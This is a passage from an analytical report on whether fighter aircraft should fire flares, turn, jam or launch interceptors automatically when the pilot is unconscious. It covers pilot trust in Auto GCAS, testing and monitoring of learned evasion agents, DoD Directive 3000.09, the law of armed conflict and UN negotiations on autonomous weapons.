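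Fewer false alarms would help the interceptor far more. If the warning system gave a false alarm on only one sortie in 10,000, p would rise to almost 70%. More frequent attacks would also raise p, which would exceed 90% if one sortie in ten came under fire, even with the original false alarm rate. A commander might therefore reasonably allow automatic interceptors during a heavy attack and forbid them on a quiet patrol, which is close to what the Defense Science Board concluded about Patriot.

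The rule ignores injuries and the value of the decoys that remain for the flight home. It assumes p is known and constant, though an enemy who spoofs the sensor can lower it at will. It also leaves out the benefit of waiting, though waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. And b depends on the pilot, because an automatic response adds little if an alert pilot was about to do the same thing and much more if the pilot is unconscious.

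The rule also counts every lost aircraft equally. Nine of the 11 American Patriot engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. Even if every mistaken shot were certain to destroy an aircraft (c = 1), the threshold with b at 0.4 would be 71%, so the rule would have permitted those engagements, but the Army considered the error rate unacceptable. The comparison is loose because Patriot was protecting people on the ground, but armed forces evidently regard killing their own side as worse than losing the same number to the enemy. A designer could represent this by multiplying c by a weight, though choosing the weight is a moral and political decision.

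### Why pilots resisted, and what changed

Pilots have long been wary of systems that override them. From the late 1980s, British researchers discussed a "safety net" that would temporarily take over from an incapacitated pilot. In *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 NATO symposium paper, Taylor, Brown and Dickson report that aircrew guardedly accepted the idea but worried about its reliability and its usefulness in combat, and that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell".

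Taylor and colleagues' alternative was the Cognitive Cockpit, an experimental British system that estimated how well the pilot was coping from brain and heart signals, the pilot's behaviour and the aircraft's situation. The computer could then take over tasks according to a plan the pilot had agreed beforehand. The team demonstrated it helping a busy pilot replan a route around a new threat. They acknowledged that using it for an incapacitated pilot would require more reliable monitoring and more work on what the computer should do.

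Pilots also put up "fierce resistance" to Auto GCAS, according to *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation hosted by ASASI, an Australian society of air safety investigators. Earlier warning systems had given them good reason for doubt, and they had learned to ignore those systems or switch them off.

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that engineers had previously defined an unnecessary warning by height above the ground. But a fighter flying level at 300 metres may be safe, while one descending at 250 m/s from the same height would hit the ground in 1.2 seconds. A warning height set for dives will therefore annoy pilots who fly low on purpose, and one set for low flying will trigger too late in a dive. Auto GCAS solved this by measuring the time left to recover.

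Auto GCAS finally entered service because of a push to reduce accidents, not because pilots demanded it. Development began in 1984, but by 1996 the US Air Force had run out of money for it, so the team sought foreign partners and found one in Sweden. Niedober and colleagues identify the turning point as a 2003 order from the Secretary of Defense to halve accidents. A later analysis concluded that fighters could meet that target only with Auto GCAS.

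### What studies of trust have found

The most detailed study of pilots' trust in Auto GCAS is *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), by Lyons, Ho and colleagues (Joseph Lyons, not the Terence Lyons of the NATO study). The researchers surveyed test pilots online, then interviewed 15 of them at Edwards Air Force Base and looked for recurring themes in the transcripts. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also valued its reliability in tests, the chevrons that show when it is about to act, and a recovery that resembles what a pilot would fly.

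The interviews explain why pilots came to trust the system, but they can't show how common that trust was. All 15 interviewees were test pilots with unusual access to the system, and one of the researchers, Mark Skoog of NASA, had worked on its development. Most operational pilots have less direct experience with it. In a survey of 142 of them, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated on them.

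Niedober and colleagues surveyed 15 engineers from the programme and interviewed 12 of them. When asked for the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto GCAS, 80% chose level 7 on the Sheridan and Verplank scale, where the computer acts and then tells the human. In the companion study of pilots, 65% chose the same level. Airline pilots in the survey described earlier, however, strongly preferred to give consent before the automation acted. People may therefore accept much more automation when they have seen a particular system work and the alternative is a crash.

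Pilots can also trust an automatic system too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who expect Auto GCAS to save them might fly more aggressively, perhaps using the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they can go. A pilot who relied on automatic flares in the same way might fly closer to enemy missiles and lose some of the safety gained.

Pilots will probably accept automatic missile evasion less readily than Auto GCAS. Interviewers asked 131 F-16 and 35 F-22 pilots what would most undermine their trust in automatic avoidance of other aircraft. Their main worry was that the system would interfere, by stopping them from closing on an opponent in a dogfight or by steering one aircraft into another in close formation. Missile evasion would interfere more often, because missile warnings are less certain than a map of the ground. It may also use manoeuvres no pilot would choose, such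 as the negative-g turn during Have Remy, and so lack the familiarity that helped pilots accept Auto GCAS.

Opinions about active cockpit aids varied widely among the 13 participants in *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation*. One who had flown both military and light aircraft pointed out that light aircraft have no ejection handles. A fighter pilot who is confident of ejecting may see less need for an automatic rescue, but an unconscious pilot cannot eject.

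In a study of drone swarms, working with an unreliable drone increased fighter pilots' workload but did not reduce their trust in the reliable drones, according to PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. If the result holds up, pilots who have used a poor automatic jammer may still trust automatic flares. However, it comes from a single experiment, and none of the drones could take over the pilot's own aircraft.

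### Testing software that has learned to evade

Auto GCAS has one basic manoeuvre and a trigger that engineers can calculate by hand. A learned agent stores its behaviour in thousands or millions of numbers, and engineers can't tell what it will do by reading them. They therefore have to look for failures by testing it in many situations, first in simulators and later in flight.

A system that passes n independent tests without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The 1,670 successful recoveries by Auto GCAS before it entered service are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.18%. The 14 successful tests of Guardrails, the software that kept the X-62A within limits, would be consistent with a rate of up to about 19%.

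Engineers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 attacks. At Have Remy's pace of roughly 17 test points a flight, those tests would take about 1,800 flights. Every change to the agent would also weaken the evidence from earlier flights.

Simulators can easily run billions of tests, but they may repeat the same error in every one. If the model of an enemy missile turns too slowly, the agent will pass every test by relying on a weakness that the real missile lacks. Air forces can't readily check this, because they may never have captured that missile and can't fire live ones at a crewed aircraft. They could use uncrewed target aircraft, at considerable cost, but would still have to guess how an enemy would combine missiles, jamming and deception. Statler warned in 1993 that complex automated systems often worked only in the most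 benign environments.

Even a good test record may not settle whether pilots should trust an AI agent. Aerospace America says DARPA's dogfighting programme is partly meant to find out what would make pilots trust AI wingmen, and calls measuring trustworthiness in air combat "more art than science".

### Monitoring it in flight

Because tests can't cover every situation, engineers add separate software that watches the agent while it flies. It can check three things.

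The system can compare the agent's inputs with those it was trained on. A simple range check would have caught the overconfident network that Scukins and colleagues built. Unfamiliar combinations are harder to catch, because each measurement may be normal on its own. Designers can train several networks separately and treat disagreement as a sign that the situation is new, but networks trained on the same flawed simulator may all make the same mistake.

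The monitor can also predict how the aircraft should respond to each command and measure the difference between the predicted and actual response. Damage, a heavy load of weapons or an inaccurate simulator would widen that difference. Lockheed Martin's monitoring software for Have Remy worked similarly. The check takes time to distinguish a real mismatch from the effects of turbulence, and a short attack may end before it has done so.

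Finally, the monitor can block commands that would break a limit, as Guardrails does. This check doesn't depend on why the agent chose the command, so it is the easiest of the three to verify. It can stop the aircraft from hitting the ground and keep the g within what the pilot can tolerate, but it can't determine whether a permitted turn will defeat the missile.

When a check fails, the computer can switch to a stored manoeuvre. But the monitor that runs the checks can also raise false alarms, and switching in the last second could spoil a turn that was working. Designers therefore have to choose how readily the monitor should intervene.

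Air forces could also let an agent run on ordinary sorties without touching the controls, recording what it would have done. This would measure cheaply, and on the squadron's own aircraft, how often it would activate unnecessarily. It would reveal much less about real attacks, because at the rate in the Iraq example, 41,000 sorties would include only nine attacks.

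## What do the rules allow without a decision by the pilot?

Automatic defences must comply with military policy and the law of war. Under current US policy, a fighter can release flares, jam a radar or dodge a missile without the pilot's approval each time. It can also fire an interceptor automatically if an operator can stop it. A weapon that automatically fires at whoever launched the missile would need approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding. The policy doesn't mention unconscious pilots, so whether an unconscious pilot can count as a supervising operator depends on how a few definitions are read.

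### Directive 3000.09

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They apply to a weapon from its design to its use in combat, and cover kinetic force, such as an interceptor's impact, and non-kinetic force, such as jamming. They include armed aircraft with a pilot on board, but exclude unguided munitions, cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons.

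Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose its targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. A weapon with an override switch still fits this definition. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though its computer may find the target, track it and time the shot.

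A pilot who switches on an automatic interceptor authorises it to engage any missile that later threatens the aircraft. This doesn't count as selecting a target, because the directive's definition of a specific target group excludes general classes and types of target. The interceptor is therefore an autonomous weapon. It would be semi-autonomous if the pilot had to approve each target.

Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. They check, among other things, that the weapon allows for human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are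 not targets, and has passed a legal review.

Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by intercepting "time-critical or saturation attacks", and select only materiel (military equipment) as targets
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again by selecting only materiel
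- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel

A missile a few seconds from a fighter is a time-critical attack, so the exemption for crewed vehicles is the most relevant one for interceptors. Exempt weapons must still undergo realistic testing and a legal review, and they must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but because the requirement includes commanders, some of that judgment can take place before the flight.

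Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told reporters that the senior review does not prohibit any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. Legislative text reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* would amend the US Code to require reports of waivers.

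### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Department of Defense's original *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) already exempted the defence of crewed vehicles. Horowitz called the 2023 update "not a major policy change", but several differences matter for a fighter.

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might intervene | A "human operator" | An "operator", defined as a person |
| Targets allowed when defending a crewed vehicle | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
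| Location of the defending weapon | On board the vehicle | On board or elsewhere on a network |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt if operator-supervised |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Exempt, with "some forms of electronic attack" as an example | Exempt, with no example |
| Lost contact with the operator of an uncrewed vehicle | A semi-autonomous weapon must not select new targets | No equivalent rule |

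Dropping the word "human" from the definition had no practical effect, since an operator is still a person.

The change in permitted targets is harder to interpret. "Materiel targets" sounds narrower than any target except a human, but a crewed fighter is military equipment with a person inside. Under either version, someone could argue that a computer selecting an aircraft has not selected its pilot. The requirement that the weapon "intercept" an attack is a better safeguard, because the word describes shooting down a missile much better than shooting down the aircraft that launched it. Neither version bans autonomous weapons that select people, but such weapons fall outside the exemptions and need senior review.

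The 2012 rule on lost contact comes closest, in either version, to addressing a silent pilot. The Pentagon decided that a drone with semi-autonomous weapons must not start choosing its own targets because its link had failed. This suggests that a machine should not gain authority when its operator is silent. But the rule concerned uncrewed vehicles, which have nobody on board to protect, whereas holding fire in a fighter under attack may kill the pilot.

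### How the directive applies to five responses

The table below applies the 2023 wording to a computer that acts without asking the pilot at the time. According to DefenseScoop (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, so there are few official decisions to compare the table with.

| Automatic response | Does the directive apply? | Is senior review necessary? |
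|---|---|---|
| Flares | Probably not | No |
| Jamming | Yes, as non-kinetic force | No |
| Evasive manoeuvre | No, if the software only flies the aircraft | No |
| Interceptor | Yes | Not if it is operator-supervised and selects only materiel |
| Return fire | Yes | Yes |

Flares are unguided and don't attack anything. American doctrine has sometimes grouped them with jammers as defensive electronic attack, so the directive could cover them. Even then, the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force would apply.

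Jamming falls more clearly within the directive, since the 2012 glossary calls electronic attack "a form of fires". The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force doesn't require an operator to supervise, so it still covers a fighter that jams a missile's radar while its pilot is unconscious. A laser that only dazzles a missile's sensor would probably qualify too. A laser that burns through the missile is more like an interceptor, but the laser's makers could argue otherwise because the directive doesn't define "kinetic".

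An evasive turn applies no force to anything outside the aircraft. The directive would cover the software if it also selected targets, for example by choosing when to fire an interceptor. A developer could avoid this by separating evasion from target selection, but that would make it harder to plan the turn and the interception together. Flight safety rules apply either way.

The rules on return fire depend on who selects the target. The HARM missile's self-protection mode is semi-autonomous if the crew approves the radar it attacks. If engineers changed it to fire without approval, the directive would treat it as a new autonomous weapon, even though the original was exempt. The engineers might argue that hitting the radar that guides an incoming missile counts as intercepting the attack, but that is a stretch because the HARM would strike the radar and possibly its operators, not the missile.

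### Can an unconscious pilot supervise?

An interceptor needs no senior review if it is operator-supervised, which means it is "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before they cause unacceptable damage. Read literally, this definition depends on the weapon's design, so an interceptor with a working cancel switch would meet it even if the pilot was unconscious.

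But the exemptions depend on how a weapon is "intended to be used". A system meant for alert pilots plausibly stays exempt if the pilot passes out. The exemption is much harder to claim for a system meant to fire on behalf of a pilot who can't respond, because its intended use involves no supervision by that pilot. The directive also bars commanders from using a weapon in ways the exemptions don't cover without the approval that other autonomous weapons need.

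A strict reading of the exemption, under which a pilot must be able to stop each shot, would exclude some of the time-critical attacks it is meant to cover. In the fastest attack considered earlier, the computer has only about a second to launch an interceptor, so even an alert pilot could hardly intervene.

Supervision makes more sense over a longer period, because an alert pilot who may be unable to stop the first mistaken shot can switch the system off before the second. If the pilot is unconscious, a faulty sensor could cause the system to fire every interceptor on board. A designer could limit this risk by allowing only one or two launches without a sign that the pilot is awake. The directive supports this kind of limit. It requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders and operators intended, and otherwise to stop or get further input, so the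 weapon has to stop if the pilot can't give that input.

Someone other than the pilot could also supervise. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, and doesn't require that person to be in the aircraft. The second crew member in a two-seat fighter would be the simplest choice, though a hard turn could make both crew members lose consciousness. A wingman could supervise over a data link, but the wingman might be under attack too, and the link could fail or add a delay.

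The directive probably allows an exempt interceptor to fire while its pilot happens to be unconscious. A system designed to fire when the pilot is unconscious should go to senior review unless another operator can stop it. Officials who are unsure whether a weapon needs this review can ask a Pentagon working group that the directive set up for such questions.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

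These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and requires it to review the directive every year.

The memorandum requires the new version to support faster adoption of AI, partly by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An unconscious pilot can do neither, but the memorandum doesn't specify who must be able to do both. It contains nothing specific about defending aircraft.

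A week later, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the pace of the update in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) argues that weaker safeguards or hurried reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to manipulate these weapons to cause such an incident. He asked six questions, including how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and protect hastily adopted systems from manipulation, and requested answers by 26 June.

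His objections apply much more to interceptors than to flares. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 support his concern about friendly fire, but people approved the shot at the British Tornado, which makes it harder to rely on human judgement as a safeguard.

The definition of an autonomous weapon is also disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes that software should count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. Reviewers of a fighter's interceptor would then have to examine the software that decides whether an approaching object is a missile, as well as the launcher. That would be sensible, since Patriot's fatal mistakes began with this kind of classification.

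The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline. An unreleased revision may exist, and the memorandum also calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and it is unknown how a revision would treat defensive systems. The Pentagon has meanwhile moved ahead with new organisations for autonomous weapons, including a command that Hegseth proposed in October (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

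Congress may set its own rules. Drafts of the fiscal 2027 defence bill include provisions on autonomous weapons policy, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate panel had approved rules on the subject by July. A statute would be harder to change than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite itself.

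### When defence counts as an attack

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the Pentagon's directive permits. Its main definition of attacks, in Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Even the use of a weapon that fires only in self-defence can therefore be an attack in the legal sense, and must follow the same rules on protecting civilians.

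The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, though it accepts many of the protocol's rules as customary law. Its Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the law of war. Britain, France, Germany and Sweden, which all build or help to build fighters, are parties to the protocol.

Releasing flares and turning away are not acts of violence, so they are not attacks. Jamming usually isn't an attack either if it only interferes with a radar signal, though lawyers disagree about when electronic effects become serious enough to count. Firing an interceptor is best treated as an attack because it uses violence against enemy equipment. The missile it targets is a lawful target with nobody inside, so the main legal concern is harm to people from falling debris or an interceptor that misses. Firing back at the launcher raises the hardest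 questions because there may be people in it or civilians nearby.

Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to check that the target is military, take precautions to spare civilians and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive. With advance consent, much of this has to happen before the flight. A commander could decide that interceptors may fire automatically over the sea but not over a city. Such limits suit interceptors but work poorly for return fire at a launcher, because nobody can know before take-off whether civilians will be near it.

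Article 36 also requires each party, when it develops or buys a new weapon, to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States requires legal reviews through its own policy. The 2012 directive expressly excluded these reviews from the requirements that could be waived in urgent cases. The 2023 waiver clause omits this exclusion, but another paragraph still requires a legal review of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that the Pentagon acquires or modifies.

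A lawyer can't easily review a weapon whose software changes within hours, as the Have Remy agents' software sometimes did. Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review if changes to an autonomous weapon's algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside its earlier approval. An exempt interceptor would not need a new senior review, but its updates would still need testing. One practical approach is to review the limits on what the software may do and keep them fixed while engineers update the rest.

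### The UN negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, they had to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. Talks stalled on the opening day over a Russian dispute about observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026).

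The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the mandate. The parties instead asked their group of experts to draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and will decide later whether it should be binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

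Supporters of a treaty have a majority but can't overcome the consensus rule. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts 98 governments in favour, though JURIST describes them as supporting binding rules or being open to negotiating such rules.

Missile defence will be hard to leave out of the drafting. A 2025 version of the experts' text described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without intervention by a human user. An automatic interceptor appears to fit that description, except perhaps for the word "lethal", since it destroys an object with nobody inside. Flares and evasive turns do not fit it. The campaigners criticised the November outcome mainly for delaying a ban on weapons that target people, so an exception for defence against missiles might attract support from both sides.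 JURIST's account of the conference mentions no such exception, and the parties have not yet agreed on the text.

### Other countries that fly advanced fighters

Russia, which operates the Su-57, argued at the conference that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. The United States also resisted new binding rules, but preferred voluntary ones. Seven countries led the push for a treaty, and three of them fly modern fighters with highly automated defences (Austria the Typhoon, Belgium the F-35 and Brazil the Gripen E). This suggests that these three don't see such defences as incompatible with binding rules, though JURIST doesn't report what any of them would permit in a cockpit.

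Britain's Ministry of Defence, which flies the Typhoon and F-35, set out its position on AI in weapons in 2022. It requires human involvement suited to the context in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. The ministry gave the example of a ship whose defences might have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react.

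By that reasoning, a British fighter's automatic interceptor could be acceptable without a conscious pilot if people had set suitable limits before the flight. The American exemption is stricter because it requires an operator who can intervene during the engagement. However, an American interceptor that failed this condition could still be approved through senior review, so the difference may be smaller in practice. The ministry's example is also a ship, whose crew can switch its defences off after a mistake, so it doesn't settle what should happen when the only person on board is unconscious.

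## Should a fighter act when its pilot is silent?

Current rules allow most automatic defences, but an air force must still decide whether to use them. Most of the moral debate concerns weapons that select their own targets, with ships, ground batteries and drones as the usual examples. An alert person can normally stop those weapons. A single-seat fighter may have no such person, because the pilot being protected is also the one who would supervise the system.

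### The case for acting

The simplest argument for automatic action is that it can save a pilot who is unable to act. The argument is especially strong for G-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC), because the pilot is usually unconscious for only seconds and, after some confusion, can fly home if the computer has kept the aircraft safe. But an automatic weapon that reacts to a false warning endangers other people without saving anyone, and the value of the pilot's life doesn't settle how much risk others should bear to protect it.

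Another argument is that a defensive weapon targets an object with nobody inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, gives this argument some support. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians. In a 2019 statement, the ICRC suggested that this practice might already mark an ethical boundary, though it noted that people had kept the ability to intervene. But a weapon may hit something its designers did not intend. In 2003, a Patriot air-defence battery killed two men in a Tornado jet that its software had classified as a missile.

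The pilot may also have consented before take-off. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients set out the care they want if they can no longer decide. Devitt's examples of actions too fast for people to follow include defensive weapons firing at incoming missiles. For such actions, people with the authority to decide would work through the choices beforehand, with expert advice and in simulations slowed to human speed.

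The medical comparison is limited because a patient's directive covers only the patient's own body. A pilot can accept the risk of a neck injury from an automatic turn, but cannot accept the risk of falling debris on behalf of people on the ground. Devitt's proposal relies instead on the authority and responsibility of commanders, which can justify more than the pilot's consent could. It also covers pilots who may not have consented freely because their squadron orders everyone to fly in automatic mode.

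### The case for waiting

A silent pilot may have chosen not to act. The F/A-18 crew that USS Gettysburg fired on in 2024 delayed ejecting and were right to. Consent given in advance largely answers this objection to automatic action, because a pilot who wants to save flares or stay hidden can change the setting. But the pilot must see the need to change it in time, and one who notices during an attack that a wingman has drifted into the line of fire may have only a second to find the switch.

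Advance consent also requires people to decide about situations they haven't seen. *Autonomous Weapons and the Right to Self-Defence* (Kleczkowska, 2023) argues that designers cannot foresee all the conditions in which a weapon will operate, so it may use force that is unnecessary or disproportionate. For the same reason, the ICRC holds that whoever activates an autonomous weapon must ensure that every strike it might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active. Instructions issued before an attack "will not, on their own, constitute sufficient precautions", because people must also do what they can to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and an unconscious pilot can't do this.

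The best response is to reduce what people have to foresee. The ICRC (2016) suggested that effective control of defensive weapons seems to require limits, such as confining the weapon to a single task. Few things approach a fighter at three times the speed of sound. If an interceptor may fire only at objects that do, over the sea and for one hour, its commander has far less to predict than the commander of a weapon that searches for targets. Some uncertainty remains because a wingman's missile could briefly fit the same description.

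### "Human in the loop"

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would require an informed human decision before the use of force, and a commander who is accountable for it. He rejects the common standard that a human must stay "in the loop", which usually means that a person approves each use of force. He thinks the phrase implies constant supervision that even ordinary weapons lack, since a crew may be unable to call back a missile after firing it. He also points out that the phrase doesn't appear in Directive 3000.09, which his office rewrote when he was a Pentagon official.

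Horowitz discusses the Phalanx, a defensive gun. A commander authorises its use, and an operator switches it to automatic when there are too many threats for a person to track. Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgement, even though nobody approves each burst of fire. By the same reasoning, a fighter's automatic interceptor could fire under human judgement while the pilot was unconscious, but this extends his argument. The Phalanx operator can see the threats when choosing automatic mode, whereas a fighter pilot might choose it an hour before any missile appears.

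The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty that would guarantee "meaningful human control" over force. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2020) explains on the campaign's behalf that operators must do more than flip a switch. They must understand the weapon and its surroundings, and have time to deliberate. But she expects that a treaty would not affect Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome, because they work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions and allow a human override.

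Like Phalanx, a fighter's interceptor would target munitions, and engineers could give it tight limits. But the fighter moves through changing airspace, and an unconscious pilot cannot override it, so Stop Killer Robots' acceptance of Phalanx doesn't automatically extend to it. The campaign has since urged governments to keep the treaty's scope wide, and its *Box I* (2025) asks them to drop the word "lethal" from the name of the weapons under negotiation. That would make it harder to argue that interceptors fall outside the treaty, though the statement seeks a ban only on weapons that target people.

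The ICRC wants a similar ban, and another on weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and with limits on their targets, duration, area and number of strikes. They would also need effective human supervision or, where necessary, a way to destroy or disable themselves. This last option might allow an interceptor to protect an unconscious pilot over empty sea, but not over a city. The ICRC doesn't apply the limits to weapons that are autonomous only in navigation, so they wouldn't cover an automatic turn.

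Horowitz and the campaigners therefore largely agree about Phalanx, but for different reasons. They would probably disagree about a fighter whose pilot is unconscious, because Horowitz looks for human judgement before the attack, while the campaigners also look for a chance to intervene during it.

The Pentagon has been inconsistent about which standard it uses. A defence official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* said in 2026 that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Horowitz's reading of the same document is more accurate. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo in January apparently removed the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If so, the Pentagon is weakening the standard that Horowitz prefers to having a human in the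 loop. He told NOTUS that Congress could write into law the central role of humans in decisions about force.

### Is defence different from attack?

Kleczkowska calls the legality of systems such as Iron Dome "indisputable" because they respond to an attack already under way and aren't designed to strike first. She advises against using autonomous weapons to strike before an attack. Her argument concerns a state's right to use force under the UN Charter, so applying it to a single aircraft extends it beyond her subject. But the central idea still applies, because once a missile is in the air, nobody has to guess whether an attack will happen.

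The distinction is weaker when "defence" describes the reason for firing. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons*, the policy researcher Zachary Kallenborn says that much depends on the word "defending" in the 2023 directive. He imagines a robot dog that carries supplies and has a cannon for self-protection. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fire on them in its own defence, and tanks usually have people inside.

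Established systems also don't divide neatly into those that stop munitions and those that attack aircraft. Docherty describes Phalanx as a weapon against munitions, but Horowitz lists aircraft among the threats it can engage. The ICRC would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, which it says include fighter jets. That limit alone would not stop a computer from firing at the enemy fighter that launched a missile.

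Defence can also support an attack, because a fighter that can shoot down missiles can fly deeper into enemy airspace and bomb the targets those missiles protected. The moral case for an interceptor therefore depends more on its target, an unoccupied missile about to kill someone, than on whether the interceptor is called defensive.

### One attack, four responses

Suppose a fighter is flying over a village at night with a wingman 500 metres away. Its pilot has just passed out, and the warning system reports a missile eight seconds from impact. The pilot switched on every automatic defence before take-off.

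| Response | Who may be harmed? | Can anyone undo it? | Who answers for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flare | Almost nobody, though a flare released very low can start a fire | No, but a mistake usually costs only cartridges | Those who wrote and approved the mission data |
| Hard turn | The pilot and the wingman | The computer can stop the turn, but nobody can undo an injury or collision | Those who designed and approved the manoeuvre, and the commander who allowed it in formation |
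| Interceptor | The wingman, others in the air and the villagers | Only if the interceptor can destroy itself in flight | The commander who allowed automatic fire there, and the developers if the software misidentified its target |
| Shot at the launcher | Its crew, nearby civilians or friendly forces | Only if the missile can destroy itself in flight | The commander, who could not have known the target |

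Releasing a flare automatically is easy to justify. An automatic turn is riskier, but the pilot and wingman it endangers could discuss it before the flight and agree to accept it, fly a wider formation or switch the function off. Firing an interceptor also endangers people on the ground, who cannot be consulted, so it needs a stronger justification than the pilot's consent. A commander might be able to justify it over open country but would struggle to over a town.

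The interceptor also leaves very little time to correct a mistake. Under the earlier assumptions about its speed, an interceptor launched at the last useful moment meets the missile about 1.7 seconds later. Even an alert wingman with a button to destroy the interceptor would have trouble recognising the error and pressing the button in that time.

The main argument for automatic action does not apply to return fire, because shooting back is unlikely to save the pilot. It might prevent a second launch or protect another aircraft, but those benefits are less certain, and a conscious wingman could decide whether to pursue them.

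Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The defence official quoted by NOTUS said responsibility for the lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". If the operator is unconscious, that mostly leaves the commander. A commander who allowed interceptors in a particular area could reasonably have considered the risk to other aircraft there, but no commander could assess in advance the risk of firing back at an unknown launcher with unknown people nearby. Docherty argues that holding someone liable for a system beyond their control would be legally difficult and arguably unjust. Her objection is much stronger for return fire than for flares.

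### A second or two to object

Giving the pilot a second or two to veto the interceptor's launch seems like a reasonable compromise, but an unconscious pilot cannot use the veto, so the interceptor would still launch automatically after the delay.

A short veto window gives an alert pilot real control only if the pilot already knows something important. For example, a pilot who has just heard a wingman announce a missile launch could cancel the automatic response at once. A pilot who first had to work out whether the alarm was real would be close to guessing and would not have the time to deliberate that Docherty requires.

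The delay may also get the pilot killed. In the earlier interceptor examples, a two-second veto period would be too long in the fastest attack, and would fit easily only if the aircraft detected the missile 15 km away. A computer could skip the veto period when there was no time for it, but pilots would need to know that it would sometimes fire an interceptor without giving them a chance to stop it.

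According to the ICRC, a weapon's speed doesn't excuse a failure to take precautions that a slower method would have allowed. This is a reason to try flares or a turn before firing the interceptor, if they would probably work and put fewer people at risk. The ICRC is concerned with harm to civilians, but an air force could apply the same principle to protect a wingman.

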